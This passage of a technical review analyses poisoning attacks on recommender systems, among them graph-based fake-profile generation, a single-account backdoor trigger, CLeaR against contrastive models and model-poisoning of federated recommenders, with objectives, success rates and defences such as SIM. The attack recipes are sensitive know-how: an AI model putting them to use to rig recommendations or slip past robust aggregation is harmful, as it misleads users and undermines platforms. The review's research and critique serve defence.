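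### GOAT and GSPAttack

In *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021) added a graph to this approach. Their attack, GOAT, first builds the graph by connecting any two items that the same person has rated. It then picks a real user's profile as a template and takes fillers from it, leaving out items with very few ratings. If too few items remain, GOAT adds others from the graph, preferring those connected to the items already chosen. As a result, a fake account rates items that real people have tended to rate together.

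A GAN then supplies the ratings. Its generator produces a random starting value for each filler and a set of link weights between the fillers. Graph convolution, the same kind of neighbourhood averaging as in LightGCN, then blends each item's rating with those of the items linked to it. This avoids profiles made up entirely of one-star and five-star ratings. The attacker gives the target four stars instead of five to make the promotion less obvious.

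Wu and colleagues tested GOAT on a dataset of 2,848 users from Douban, a Chinese film site. The table shows HR@10 for a single target when the number of fake accounts was 5% of the number of real users. The influence-function attack in the comparison optimises fake profiles for their effect on the most influential real users.

| Victim model | Average attack | AUSH | Influence-function attack | GOAT |
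|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR matrix factorization | 1.2% | 17.6% | 39.5% | 63.6% |
| APR, a variant of BPR trained with small disturbances | 0.2% | 19.6% | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| NeuMF | 4.1% | 6.7% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| NGCF, a graph network | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.1% |

GOAT's gains were largest on the first two models and smallest on the graph network, NGCF. The gains disappeared with 1% fake accounts. GOAT then reached no users through the first three models and 0.04% of users through NGCF, where the random attack reached 0.12%. The large percentages in the table also depend on one target item, which may have been unusually easy to promote.

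When Wu and colleagues promoted ten targets at once, GOAT lost most of its lead. Its hit ratio on the BPR model fell to 7.7%, just ahead of the influence-function attack's 7.5%. The attack had not become weaker overall, because the hit ratio is averaged over the ten targets. A ratio of 7.7% corresponds to about 0.77 target items in each user's list, compared with 0.64 in the single-target test.

It is unclear how much the graph network contributes, because Wu and colleagues did not test it separately from the choice of fillers. The generator's loss rewards plausible ratings and contains no estimate of whether the target will be recommended. Its examples of "real" ratings are item averages, which pull its output towards that of the average attack. BPR also normally ignores the number of stars in a rating. If the experiment used BPR this way, the gain on it came from the choice of fillers,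 not from the ratings the graph convolution produced.

GSPAttack, by Thanh Toan Nguyen and colleagues (2023), is graph-based in both senses, because it targets recommenders built on graph networks and learns which edges to create. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) describes it as combining a surrogate of the recommendation model with the generation of fake users and their interactions, while preserving correlations in the data. *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, by Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), describes the generator as a GAN that learns the fake users' representations and connections.

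A surrogate graph network can supply the feedback that GOAT's generator lacks by estimating a fake edge's effect before the attacker creates any accounts. An edge that looks natural may still have little effect, for example if it leads to a hub. The generator keeps the attack from using effective but implausible combinations of items.

### One fake account, or none

All of these attacks need dozens of fake accounts or more. Li, Jin and colleagues tried to achieve the same effect with a backdoor attack whose hidden trigger is a single fake account connected to 20 target items.

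A small network averages the embeddings of the 20 targets and converts the result into an embedding for the fake account. This network trains together with a LightGCN recommender on three losses. The first is the ordinary BPR loss. The second trains the model to rank the targets above similar items for a chosen audience when the trigger is present. The third keeps the targets and similar items, as a group, in their usual position, so the audience's recommendations look normal before the attack.

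On four datasets, target items reached the top 10 recommendations for at least 99% of the chosen audience. In the same test, GSPAttack put target items in the top 10 for 63% to 75% of the audience, and random profiles did so for 19% to 27%, even with fake accounts equal to 20% of users.

The comparison is unequal because this attacker takes part in training the recommender and sets the fake account's embedding directly, while someone who only registers an account can do neither. The edge weights along the chain also suggest that one ordinary account could not have this effect. On Gowalla, the average place has about 25 visitors, so an edge between such a place and an account with 20 connections has a weight of only about 0.04. Most of the effect probably comes from training the model to respond to the trigger.

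The attack is also easier to detect than it first appears. Li, Jin and colleagues report that accuracy fell by no more than 5%, which is true in percentage points, but on the Amazon data the hit rate for items that users actually chose fell from 20.1% to 17.1%, a relative loss of 15%. On Gowalla, targets filled 92% of the places in the audience's top-10 lists, which those users would probably notice.

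Wang, Liu and Shen (2023), in *Revisiting Item Promotion in GNN-Based Collaborative Filtering*, created no fake accounts at all. Their attacker persuades a few existing users to click on or buy the target, for example by sending them vouchers, and has to decide whom to approach. The attacker knows the graph and the trained LightGCN model, and maximises

$$\frac{1}{|U'|}\sum_{u \in U'}\Bigl[\lambda \ln \sigma(\hat x_{ut}) - (1-\lambda)\sum_{j \in L_u,\, j \neq t} \ln \sigma(\hat x_{uj})\Bigr]$$

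where $\hat x_{ut}$ is the target's score for user $u$ and $L_u$ is that user's current list. The first part raises the target's score, and the second lowers the scores of the items it has to displace. The attacker differentiates this with respect to each missing edge and adds the few edges with the largest gradients.

The set $U'$ contains only users for whom $\sigma(\hat x_{ut})$ is already at least 0.95. As in DADA, the attack concentrates on users who are close to receiving the recommendation. When Wang, Liu and Shen included all users, the attack reached far fewer of them. They also considered only edges that lead to the target, which on Gowalla reduces the number of gradients from 1.2 billion to 29,858, one for each user.

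For unpopular places on Gowalla, the attacker could add seven edges. The table shows how many other users then had the target in their top 50, averaged over 30 targets.

| How the attacker chose the seven users | Trained model kept fixed | Model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.7 | 8.8 |
| Most active users | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Highest predicted scores for the target | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| Gradient attack | 41.4 | 23.4 |

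With the model held fixed, the gradient attack reached 59 times as many users as random selection. After retraining, it reached fewer than three times as many, because its result fell by almost half while random selection improved. For moderately popular places, with three added edges, the gradient attack reached 20.5 users after retraining and random selection reached 14.9.

The attack computes its gradients on the assumption that the starting embeddings stay fixed, the shortcut that Tang and colleagues criticised in earlier work. The attack is better suited to a service that updates its graph between training runs than to one that retrains with every update.

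## CLeaR: attacking recommenders trained by contrastive learning

LightGCN learns from recorded interactions alone. Many newer graph recommenders keep its structure but add a second training task called contrastive learning. Training creates two slightly altered versions, or views, of each user and item, and the model learns to match the two views of the same user or item. SGL, an early model of this kind, creates the views by deleting random nodes or edges from the graph. SimGCL adds a little random noise to the embeddings instead, and XSimGCL is a faster version of SimGCL.

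Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* that contrastive learning makes individual items easier to promote with fake profiles, although it also makes recommendations more accurate and less sensitive to noisy data. Their attack, CLeaR (Contrastive Learning Recommendation Attack), tries to amplify the property they hold responsible for this vulnerability.

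### How InfoNCE spreads embeddings out

Most contrastive recommenders use a loss called InfoNCE:

$$L_{\text{CL}} = -\sum_p \ln \frac{\exp(z'_p \cdot z''_p / \tau)}{\sum_n \exp(z'_p \cdot z''_n / \tau)}$$

Here $z'_p$ and $z''_p$ are the two views of a user or item $p$, scaled to length 1 so that their dot product measures similarity from −1 to 1. The sum in the denominator compares $p$ with every user or item $n$, including $p$ itself. The temperature $\tau$, often about 0.2, controls how strongly the loss reacts to close neighbours. Training minimises the BPR loss plus a small multiple of this loss.

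Suppose there are only two items, each with two identical views, and $\tau$ is 0.2. If the items' similarity is 0.9, each item adds 0.47 to the loss. If their embeddings are at right angles, each item adds 0.007. Training therefore pushes the items' embeddings apart, even if the same people like both items.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved a general version of this. As the number of comparisons grows without limit, the loss splits into two terms. One is smallest when the two views of each example have the same embedding, and the other is smallest when the embeddings are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, if that is possible.

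In recommenders, most of the benefit of contrastive learning comes from spreading embeddings out. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Are Graph Augmentations Necessary?*, trained a version of SGL with identical views, so that the contrastive loss could only push embeddings apart. On Yelp data, this version kept nearly 90% of the best SGL version's gain in accuracy over LightGCN. But too much spreading reduces accuracy. When they trained on the contrastive loss alone, accuracy fell to less than half of LightGCN's, because nothing kept users close to the items they had chosen.

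BPR has the opposite effect, because it pulls users towards the items they chose, and popular items are chosen more often. If training on the MovieLens-1M data samples one unchosen film at random for each interaction, each film repels users at most about 70 times in a full pass, the average number of interactions per film. A film chosen by five users is close to that limit but attracts users only five times, while a film chosen by 1,000 users attracts them 1,000 times. Users therefore gather around the popular films, and LightGCN's averaging draws them closer still. An attacker's target is usually an unpopular item outside these clusters.

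### Steady accuracy, more exposure

In a pilot experiment, Wang and colleagues injected random fake profiles into data from Douban and from Epinions, a product review site. They compared LightGCN with four contrastive models, SGL, SimGCL, XSimGCL and SSL4Rec (which contrasts items by their features). The contrastive models' overall accuracy stayed stable, as measured by Recall@50 (the share of a user's held-out items that appear in their top 50 recommendations). But the target items gained more exposure in all four than in LightGCN.

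In the main experiments on Epinions, with fake accounts equal to 1% of users, random profiles gave the target items an HR@50 of 0.42% in LightGCN and 0.82% to 1.61% in the contrastive models. Without an attack, the targets' hit ratio in the contrastive models was at most 0.01%. Contrastive training therefore made the fake clicks more effective, but it didn't get these unpopular items recommended by itself.

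The size of the effect depends on the data and the model. On MovieLens-1M, SGL's hit ratio under random injection was 0.21%, close to LightGCN's 0.20%. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later reported an HR@50 of 0.09% for LightGCN and 1.08% for SimGCL under the random attack on Douban. LightCCF, a newer contrastive model, reached only 0.04%, so contrastive training does not always make a recommender easier to attack.

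### The argument from singular values

Wang and colleagues explain the weakness through the singular values of a matrix $Z$ that stacks all the embeddings. These values measure how far the embeddings extend along a set of perpendicular directions, and the spectrum lists them from largest to smallest. If the embeddings lie close to a single line, the first value is large and the others are near zero. The values are more equal, and the spectrum flatter, when the embeddings spread in many directions.

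For $N$ users and items, with singular values $\sigma'_j$ in one view and $\sigma''_j$ in the other, the paper derives this upper bound:

$$L_{\text{CL}} < N \max_j \sigma'_j \sigma''_j - \sum_j \sigma'_j \sigma''_j + N \ln N$$

To derive this result, Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and replace every term in each denominator's sum with the largest one. They assume that a view's closest match is its own partner, and that the two views have the same singular vectors and differ only in their singular values.

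Suppose there are 11 embeddings of length 1 and the two views are identical. The squares of the singular values then add to 11. With singular values of (3, 1, 1), the bound without the constant $N \ln N$ is 11 × 9 − 11 = 88. With the flatter spectrum (2, 2, √3), it is 11 × 4 − 11 = 33. The second term is 11 in both cases, so all the improvement comes from reducing the largest singular value.

Wang and colleagues treat minimising this bound as equivalent to minimising the loss, but a lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower loss. In this example, adding the constant, 26.4, gives bounds of about 114 and 59, which are too high to restrict the loss. With identical views and a temperature of 1, the loss can never exceed 26.4, its value when all 11 embeddings coincide.

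The singular values also do not determine the loss. If six of the 11 embeddings point in one direction and the other five in the opposite direction, the singular values are (√11, 0, 0), the same as when all 11 coincide. The loss is 20.2 in the first case and 26.4 in the second.

A flatter spectrum probably does tend to lower the loss, for a simpler reason. The sum of the squared similarities between every pair of embeddings equals the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. That is 83 for (3, 1, 1) and 41 for (2, 2, √3), so embeddings with a flatter spectrum are less strongly aligned with one another on average. The spectra that Wang and colleagues measured also fit this explanation. LightGCN's singular values fell sharply after the first few, while those of the contrastive models declined more gradually.

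In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a more direct link between singular values and popularity. The dominant direction in the table of scores that a model predicts for each user-item pair matched the items' popularity almost exactly, with a cosine similarity above 0.98, even for XSimGCL. The more the largest singular value exceeded the others, the more the model favoured popular items. Lin and colleagues therefore proposed penalising that value during training to give less popular items a better chance. If CLeaR's premise is right, this remedy would also help attackers promote unpopular targets.

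### What CLeaR optimises

CLeaR is a white-box attack in its main form, although Wang and colleagues also tested it through surrogate models. The attacker maximises a dispersion objective plus a weighted rank-promotion objective:

$$L_{\text{atk}} = L_D + \alpha L_R$$

The dispersion objective, $L_D$, rewards a flatter spectrum. In principle, the attacker could compute the singular values and push them towards a gently sloping curve. But a full decomposition is slow, and tracing gradients back through it is numerically unstable. CLeaR instead adapts a shortcut from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Feature Augmentation for Graph Contrastive Learning and Beyond*. The method starts with a random vector $r$ and computes

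$$v = Z^{\top} Z r, \qquad \hat Z = Z - \frac{Z v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying by $Z^{\top}Z$ scales the part of $r$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. With singular values of 3, 1 and 1, the part of $r$ along the first direction grows ninefold and the rest stays the same, so $v$ points mostly along the first direction. The subtraction then removes the part of the embeddings along $v$. Averaged over random starting vectors, the singular values 3, 1 and 1 become about 0.46, 0.92 and 0.92. Zhang and colleagues showed that the method shrinks all the singular values on average, and the larger ones by a greater proportion, although Wang and colleagues describe it as amplifying the smaller ones.

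CLeaR does not give the flattened embeddings to the recommender. It uses the size of the subtracted part as a measure of how dominant the main direction is, and chooses fake interactions that reduce it:

$$L_D = -\frac{\lVert Z v v^{\top} \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

Spreading the embeddings out gives every unpopular item a better chance, including the target's competitors. The rank-promotion objective, $L_R$, favours the targets specifically. Like DLAttack, it compares a target's score with that of the last item on a user's list:

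$$L_R = \sum_u \sum_t g(\hat x_{ut} - \hat x_{u\ell}), \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ e^x - 1 & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is a target that user $u$ has not chosen, and $\ell$ is the lowest-ranked non-target item on the user's list. The slope of $g$ is 0.14 when the target scores 2 points below $\ell$ and 0.90 when it scores 0.1 points below, so users who are close to receiving the recommendation count for more. Once the target scores above $\ell$, the slope stays at 1. As written, the objective therefore keeps rewarding higher scores for users who already see the target, whereas DADA ignores those users.

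The attack starts with empty fake profiles and alternates between the two levels of the attacker's problem. The inner step retrains the recommender, and the outer step adjusts fractional fake clicks to increase $L_{\text{atk}}$. Each fake account then clicks all the targets and the items with the highest fractional values, up to its click limit. The attack repeats both steps until the profiles stop changing. On Douban, this took 6 to 15 minutes, depending on the victim model, compared with about 8 seconds for random profiles.

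### What each objective contributes

Wang and colleagues ran CLeaR with each objective alone and with both, using ten unpopular target items and fake accounts equal to 1% of users. The table shows HR@50 and includes their random-attack results for comparison.

| Data and victim model | Random attack | Dispersion only | Rank promotion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions, SSL4Rec | 0.82% | 1.58% | 3.59% | 5.56% |
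| Epinions, SGL | 1.51% | 1.68% | 2.19% | 4.15% |
| Epinions, SimGCL | 1.17% | 0.94% | 3.03% | 3.42% |
| Epinions, XSimGCL | 1.61% | 2.45% | 3.01% | 4.70% |
| Douban, SSL4Rec | 0.19% | 0.57% | 1.36% | 1.81% |
| Douban, SGL | 0.38% | 0.47% | 0.51% | 1.01% |
| Douban, SimGCL | 0.58% | 0.51% | 0.76% | 0.99% |
| Douban, XSimGCL | 0.59% | 0.35% | 0.64% | 1.00% |

The combination gave the highest result in every row. For SGL on Epinions, it reached 4.15%, slightly more than the sum of the two separate results. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as synergistic, but the combined result exceeded that sum in only four of the eight rows.

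The evidence for dispersion alone is weaker, because dispersion did better than random fillers in five rows and worse in three. Every fake account clicks the targets, which probably explains much of the result in both columns. The ablation measures only hits, so it doesn't confirm that CLeaR flattened the victim's spectrum. CLeaR outperformed the other attacks even on models without a contrastive loss, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend entirely on InfoNCE.

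Wang and colleagues say they limited each fake profile to the length of an average real one, which on Epinions is fewer than seven interactions. A profile that short cannot include all ten targets, let alone any fillers, so the Epinions experiment must have departed from the stated rule in some way. Douban doesn't have this problem, because its average user has about 285 interactions. However, the HR@50 reported on Douban for the full attack on SimGCL is 0.99% in this test and 1.59% elsewhere in the paper.

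Two later studies, both sharing authors with the original paper, re-ran CLeaR and got conflicting results. When Qiao and colleagues gave the attackers a random 25% of the data, CLeaR did slightly worse than random profiles against SimGCL on two MovieLens datasets and less than half as well on Douban, with an HR@50 of 0.48% compared with 1.08%. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that CLeaR beat random profiles against SimGCL on MovieLens-1M, with an HR@10 of 0.64% compared with 0.18%. The missing data may explain Qiao and colleagues' result, because CLeaR, unlike random profiles, depends on good estimates of the victim's embeddings.

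### The 2025 follow-up and its defence

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) extended the original work in *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*. They repeated the pilot with the Gowalla dataset and with RecDCL, a newer contrastive model, and again found that contrastive models gave the targets more exposure than LightGCN did. They also repeated the claim that minimising the upper bound amounts to minimising the loss.

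CLeaR was weaker in the new experiments. On Douban data of the same size, its HR@50 against XSimGCL was 0.36%, down from 1.00% in the first paper. The random attack's HR@50 also fell, from 0.59% to 0.26%. The new experiments used longer embeddings and an extra graph layer, which may explain some of the drop.

The main addition is a defence called Spectral Irregularity Mitigation, or SIM. It looks for suspicious items rather than suspicious accounts. SIM first finds the main directions of the item embeddings and tries to reconstruct each item from those directions alone. It then flags item $i$ if its reconstruction error $\epsilon_i$ is unusually large:

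$$\epsilon_i \ge \mu + \gamma s$$

where $\mu$ is the average error, $s$ is the standard deviation and $\gamma$ sets the strictness. If the average is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a $\gamma$ of 1 flags items with errors of 0.25 or more, and a $\gamma$ of 3 flags those with 0.35 or more.

Wang and colleagues argue that fake clicks tie a target to an unnatural mix of users, so its embedding no longer fits the pattern of ordinary items. They expect the mismatch to be clearer in contrastive models because they think those models' main directions describe ordinary items better. That isn't obvious, because a flatter spectrum leaves more of every embedding outside any fixed number of main directions. In the example with 11 embeddings, the first direction accounts for 9/11 of the total squared length under (3, 1, 1) but only 4/11 under (2, 2, √3). Still, when they attacked XSimGCL with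 CLeaR, the targets had visibly larger errors than normal items on all three datasets.

SIM keeps the flagged items but adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to the average similarity between each flagged item and the users closest to it. Training then pushes these items away from their most likely audience. SIM updates the list of flagged items after every pass through the data.

The table shows CLeaR's HR@50 against XSimGCL under SIM and two partial versions of it. One deletes all flagged items and retrains the model, and the other applies the penalty to 500 randomly chosen unpopular items.

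| Data | No defence | Delete flagged items | Penalise random items | Full SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douban | 0.36% | 0% | 0.33% | 0% |
| Epinions | 1.64% | 0% | 1.53% | 1.44% |
| Gowalla | 0.15% | 0% | 0.13% | 0.03% |

SIM stopped the attack completely on Douban, and accuracy rose slightly on all three datasets. SIM barely helped on Epinions, where penalising random items was almost as effective. Deleting the flagged items brought the hit ratio there to zero, so the detector had found all ten targets and it was the penalty that failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that users and items on Epinions have so few interactions that separating them also breaks genuine associations.

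The paper also reports that SIM cut hit ratios at least tenfold on Douban and Gowalla, but on Gowalla the reductions across the 24 combinations of model and attack ranged from only 1.1-fold to 9.5-fold.

Finding every target is less impressive if the detector also flags many honest items. If reconstruction errors followed a bell curve, a $\gamma$ of 1 would flag about 16% of items, or roughly 5,800 of the 36,821 on Douban, to catch ten targets. Deleting the flagged items lowered Recall@50 by 13% on Douban, 10% on Gowalla and 6% on Epinions compared with full SIM, so the detector flagged items that real users wanted. The penalty is gentler than deletion, but it still pushes wrongly flagged items away from the users most likely to want them. Average recall may not reflect much of that harm if the flagged items are unpopular, because each accounts for few of the held-out choices. An operator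 would need to check how often those items still reach the people who like them.

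## PipAttack: poisoning a recommender trained on users' devices

Almost all the attacks described so far influence a recommender only through the clicks or ratings of fake accounts. In federated recommendation, users' devices do part of the training, so an attacker who controls some of them can change the model more directly.

### Training without collecting the data

A federated recommender divides its parameters between the users and a central server. Each user's history and embedding stay on that user's phone or computer. The server keeps the item embeddings and, in some models, a neural network that turns a user embedding and an item embedding into a score. In each training round, the server sends these shared parameters to a random group of users. Each device updates its own user's embedding, calculates the gradient of its loss with respect to the shared parameters, and uploads that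 gradient. The server then averages the uploads:

$$\Theta_{t+1} = \Theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{|U_t|}\sum_{u \in U_t} g_u$$

Here $\Theta_t$ stands for the shared parameters in round $t$, $U_t$ is the group of users, $g_u$ is the gradient from user $u$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Some systems sum the gradients instead of averaging them.

This design hides the data that most learned attacks depend on. LOKI, for example, needs every user's history, but an attacker of a federated recommender sees only the histories and embeddings of their own accounts. The uploads reveal little about what a person chose, even to the server, because each device also sends gradients for randomly sampled items that its user did not choose. *FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) notes that people therefore commonly considered federated recommenders fairly secure.

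However, every participating device receives the current item embeddings, which a centralized service would normally keep private. A malicious device can also upload any numbers, so it can choose how far and in which direction to move the target item, rather than leaving both to the training rule as a fake click does in a centralized recommender. If one of 600 devices multiplies its gradient by 600, it contributes as much to the average as 600 devices that upload the original gradient. An upload that large is easy to notice, so attackers usually limit its size or keep it close to a genuine one.

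### PipAttack's three losses

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PipAttack*, proposed an early model-poisoning attack on federated recommenders, which they presented at a conference in 2022. PipAttack does not generate fake interactions. The attacker's accounts train normally for several passes through the data and then start to upload gradients designed to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{exp}} + \alpha L_{\text{pop}} + \gamma L_{\text{dis}}$$

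The first term, explicit promotion, raises the target item's score on the attacker's own accounts:

$$L_{\text{exp}} = -\sum_f \ln \hat y_{ft}$$

where $\hat y_{ft}$ is the score, between 0 and 1, that the model predicts for account $f$ and target $t$. An account adds 2.3 to the loss if the score is 0.1 and only 0.1 if it is 0.9. This works much like a fake click on the target, and it raises the target's score for honest users who resemble the attacker's accounts. With few such accounts, though, the honest uploads can drown out the effect.

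The popularity term makes the target look like a popular item. Recommenders tend to place popular items near one another, so an item's embedding gives away roughly how popular it is. The attacker trains a small neural network to sort item embeddings into high, medium and low popularity, then keeps this classifier fixed and moves the target's embedding $h_t$ to reduce

$$L_{\text{pop}} = -\ln f_{\text{top}}(h_t)$$

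where $f_{\text{top}}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the most popular group. The loss falls from 3.0 to 0.1 as this probability rises from 5% to 90%.

The classifier draws on all the popular items at once. Pulling the target towards a single popular film would be simpler, but it would work best on users who like that film, and the attacker cannot see who they are. The bandwagon attack also links the target to popular items, but does it by adding clicks on bestsellers instead of moving the embedding directly. An embedding could fool a fixed classifier without resembling popular items, but when Zhang and colleagues plotted the embeddings, the target had moved into the most popular cluster.

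The attacker must know which items are popular. Zhang and colleagues argue that this information is often public, since music services display popular tracks and shopping sites show sales figures. Their datasets had no such figures, so they counted interactions in the full data and labelled the top 10% of items as high popularity, the next 35% as medium and the rest as low. Real charts would probably give the attacker less accurate labels.

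*Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to the BPR loss. But PipAttack's experiments used cross-entropy, which trains scores towards 1 for chosen items and 0 for sampled unchosen ones, so the clustering is not specific to BPR.

The distance term keeps each malicious upload $\tilde g_f$ close to $\bar g$, the average of the gradients that the attacker's accounts would have uploaded if they had behaved normally:

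$$L_{\text{dis}} = \sum_f \lVert \tilde g_f - \bar g \rVert_2$$

Without the distance term, the malicious uploads contained far more zeros than honest ones. Promoting one item requires no changes to the other item embeddings, while an ordinary user's upload changes every item in their history. Zhang and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the distributions of malicious and honest gradients, which is zero when the two are identical. It was 0.005 with the distance term and 0.177 without it.

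That comparison may overstate how well the attack hides. Each item embedding has 64 numbers, so the target accounts for 64 of about 237,000 item parameters on MovieLens-1M. A large change to the target's embedding would barely affect the overall distribution, but a server that checked each item separately might notice it.

### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested PipAttack on MovieLens-1M and on Amazon data with 13,174 users and 5,970 phone-related products. The target was the least popular item in each dataset. They measured its exposure rate (ER@5), the share of users whose top 5 recommendations include the target. Malicious accounts made up 10% to 40% of users on MovieLens and 5% to 30% on Amazon.

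With the smallest share on each dataset, PipAttack put the target in every user's top 5 after about 40 passes through the data. It outperformed two general attacks on federated learning, explicit promotion alone, and fake profiles with random or popular fillers. The attacks that uploaded false gradients generally did better than those that used fake clicks.

Ten percent of MovieLens users is about 600 accounts, ten times the usual budget in centralized experiments, though Zhang and colleagues call this a small number of malicious users. The attack needed a smaller share on Amazon, probably because its data is sparser. An honest device pushes an unpopular target down when it samples the target as an item its user did not choose. In these experiments, each device sampled four unchosen items for every chosen one. A typical MovieLens user has 166 interactions, so the device samples about 660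 of the 3,540 other films and has a 19% chance of including the target. In a round with 540 honest devices, about 100 push the target down, while 60 malicious ones push it up. A typical Amazon user has only eight interactions, so the chance is about 0.5%, and only about three of 626 honest devices push the target down, against 33 malicious ones.

When 20% of accounts were malicious, the attack still reached full exposure without the popularity term, but it took 17 passes on MovieLens and 14 on Amazon, which Zhang and colleagues describe as far slower than the complete attack. The popularity term mattered more when fewer accounts were malicious. In Rong and colleagues' later test on MovieLens-1M, with 10% malicious accounts, explicit promotion alone achieved an ER@5 of 0%, while PipAttack reached 95%. Both reached 100% with 20% malicious accounts.

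Zhang and colleagues also replaced the server's plain average with two more robust rules, trimmed mean and Bulyan. Trimmed mean sorts the uploaded values for each parameter, removes the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. If five devices upload −1, 0, 0, 1 and 12, the plain average is 2.4, but trimming one value from each end lowers it to 0.33. Bulyan first discards whole uploads that are far from the others and then trims what remains. On MovieLens, with 20% malicious accounts, PipAttack kept an ER@5 of 100% under both rules. Zhang and colleagues credit the distance term, since both rules remove outliers. They did not test Krum, which keeps only the upload most similar to the others, because it makes recommendations much less accurate.

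### Does the attack damage recommendations?

An operator may notice an attack if recommendations get worse for everyone. Zhang and colleagues reported that accuracy remained competitive under PipAttack. In Rong and colleagues' test, however, PipAttack reduced the share of users whose held-out film appeared in their top 10 recommendations from 59.4% to 43.8%.

The size of that drop is suspicious because accuracy was between 43% and 45% under PipAttack and three other attacks, whatever the share of malicious accounts. It stayed in that range even when an attack failed to promote the target at all. Rong and colleagues ran these attacks with PipAttack's original settings, so the recommender may have been less accurate in those runs even without an attack.

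A more recent paper, *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller loss. In its test on MovieLens-1M, PipAttack reduced the same kind of accuracy from 7.8% to 7.2%, a relative loss of 9%. On the Steam games dataset the relative loss was 2%, but the attack also failed to promote its target there. PipAttack probably makes recommendations worse when it succeeds, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

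### Attackers who know less

FedRecAttack uses a small number of public interactions, such as likes, follows and comments, instead of information about which items are popular. The attacker takes the item embeddings that the server sends out, finds the user embeddings that best explain these interactions, and calculates how to change the item embeddings so that the target overtakes the last item on each estimated user's list. The loss uses the function $g$ that CLeaR later borrowed, but applies it to the last item's score minus the target's, whereas CLeaR subtracts them in the opposite order. The slope is therefore 1 while the target is behind and falls to 0.14 once the target leads by 2 points, so the attack largely stops raising the target after it succeeds. Rong and colleagues think this explains why accuracy fell only from 59.4% to 59.0% with 10% malicious accounts.

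Rong and colleagues compared FedRecAttack with DLAttack on MovieLens-100K. The table shows the share of users with a target item in their top 10 recommendations. The attacker knew 1% of the interactions in FedRecAttack and all of them in DLAttack.

| Malicious accounts | DLAttack, fake clicks | FedRecAttack, false gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.07% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| 3% | 1.11% | 74.49% |
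| 5% | 2.06% | 94.75% |

False gradients were no better than fake clicks when the attacker controlled 1% of accounts, but far more effective at 3%. FedRecAttack limits the size of each upload, so a few malicious accounts probably cannot outweigh the honest devices that push the target down. With enough malicious accounts, the target can rise in every round. Without the public data, the target's exposure fell to zero.

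*Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios* (Rong, He and Chen, 2022) removed that requirement. The simpler of its two attacks, A-ra, invents ten random user embeddings and uploads gradients that raise the target's score for them. A-hum first adjusts the invented embeddings until the target scores badly for them, so that the attack concentrates on users who are unlikely to be recommended the target. On MovieLens-1M, with 0.1% malicious accounts (about six), A-hum reached a final ER@5 of 57% and A-ra reached 23%.

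Six accounts can do this without any knowledge of real users, probably because the recommender scores items with a shared neural network. The invented embeddings start very close to zero, so they encode almost no preferences, and raising the target's score for them trains the network to score the target highly for almost anyone. This would not work with plain matrix factorization, where the gradient for an item is proportional to the user's embedding and would also be close to zero.

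Other attacks estimate popularity from the model itself. PoisonFRS, as Yan and colleagues describe it, treats the average of all item embeddings as representing an unpopular item, and items far from it as popular. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) also lists HidAttack, which uses trial and error during training to find the most effective false gradients.

### Spattack: promoting an item to one group

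These attackers try to reach all users. Yan and colleagues argue that a real attacker might prefer a particular group, such as older people if the target is a health supplement, because fewer users outside that group would see the strange recommendation and report it.

Spattack's attacker first chooses some items that the group is likely to have used, such as medications. Each malicious device then invents two sets of user embeddings, one for people who chose those items and one for people who chose random other items. It keeps both sets fixed and changes the shared parameters to minimise

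$$-\ln \hat y_{at} - \ln(1 - \hat y_{bt})$$

where $a$ is an invented member of the group, $b$ is an invented outsider and $t$ is the target. If the target scores 0.9 for both, the loss is 2.4. If it scores 0.9 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, the loss is only 0.2.

On MovieLens-1M and Steam, this basic version reached nobody, probably because the two sets of invented users were too similar. The full attack pushes the two sets apart, adds more items related to the group, moves the target's embedding towards those items, and adjusts the balance between the two goals during training.

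Yan and colleagues compared Spattack with seven earlier attacks, using 0.1% malicious accounts on MovieLens-1M and 0.2% on the other datasets. Each cell shows ER@5 for the chosen group, then for all other users.

| Data | PipAttack | FedRecAttack | A-hum | Spattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 100% / 14.0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 13.9% | 100% / 6.3% |
| MovieLens-1M | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 3.8% |
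| Steam | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 9.6% | 100% / 6.3% |

Yan and colleagues also average the exposure inside the group with the share of other users who do not see the target. PipAttack scores 50% on both MovieLens-1M and Steam, even though it reached everyone on one dataset and nobody on the other. The score is therefore useful for judging how well an attack singles out a group, but not how strong the attack is.

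In a test by Yan and colleagues on MovieLens-1M, PipAttack worked with six accounts, whereas the smallest test by Zhang and colleagues used about 600. Yan and colleagues used embeddings of 8 numbers instead of 64 and a smaller step size, and either could explain part of the difference. With the same recommender settings, PipAttack failed completely on Steam, so there is no single share of accounts at which it starts to work.

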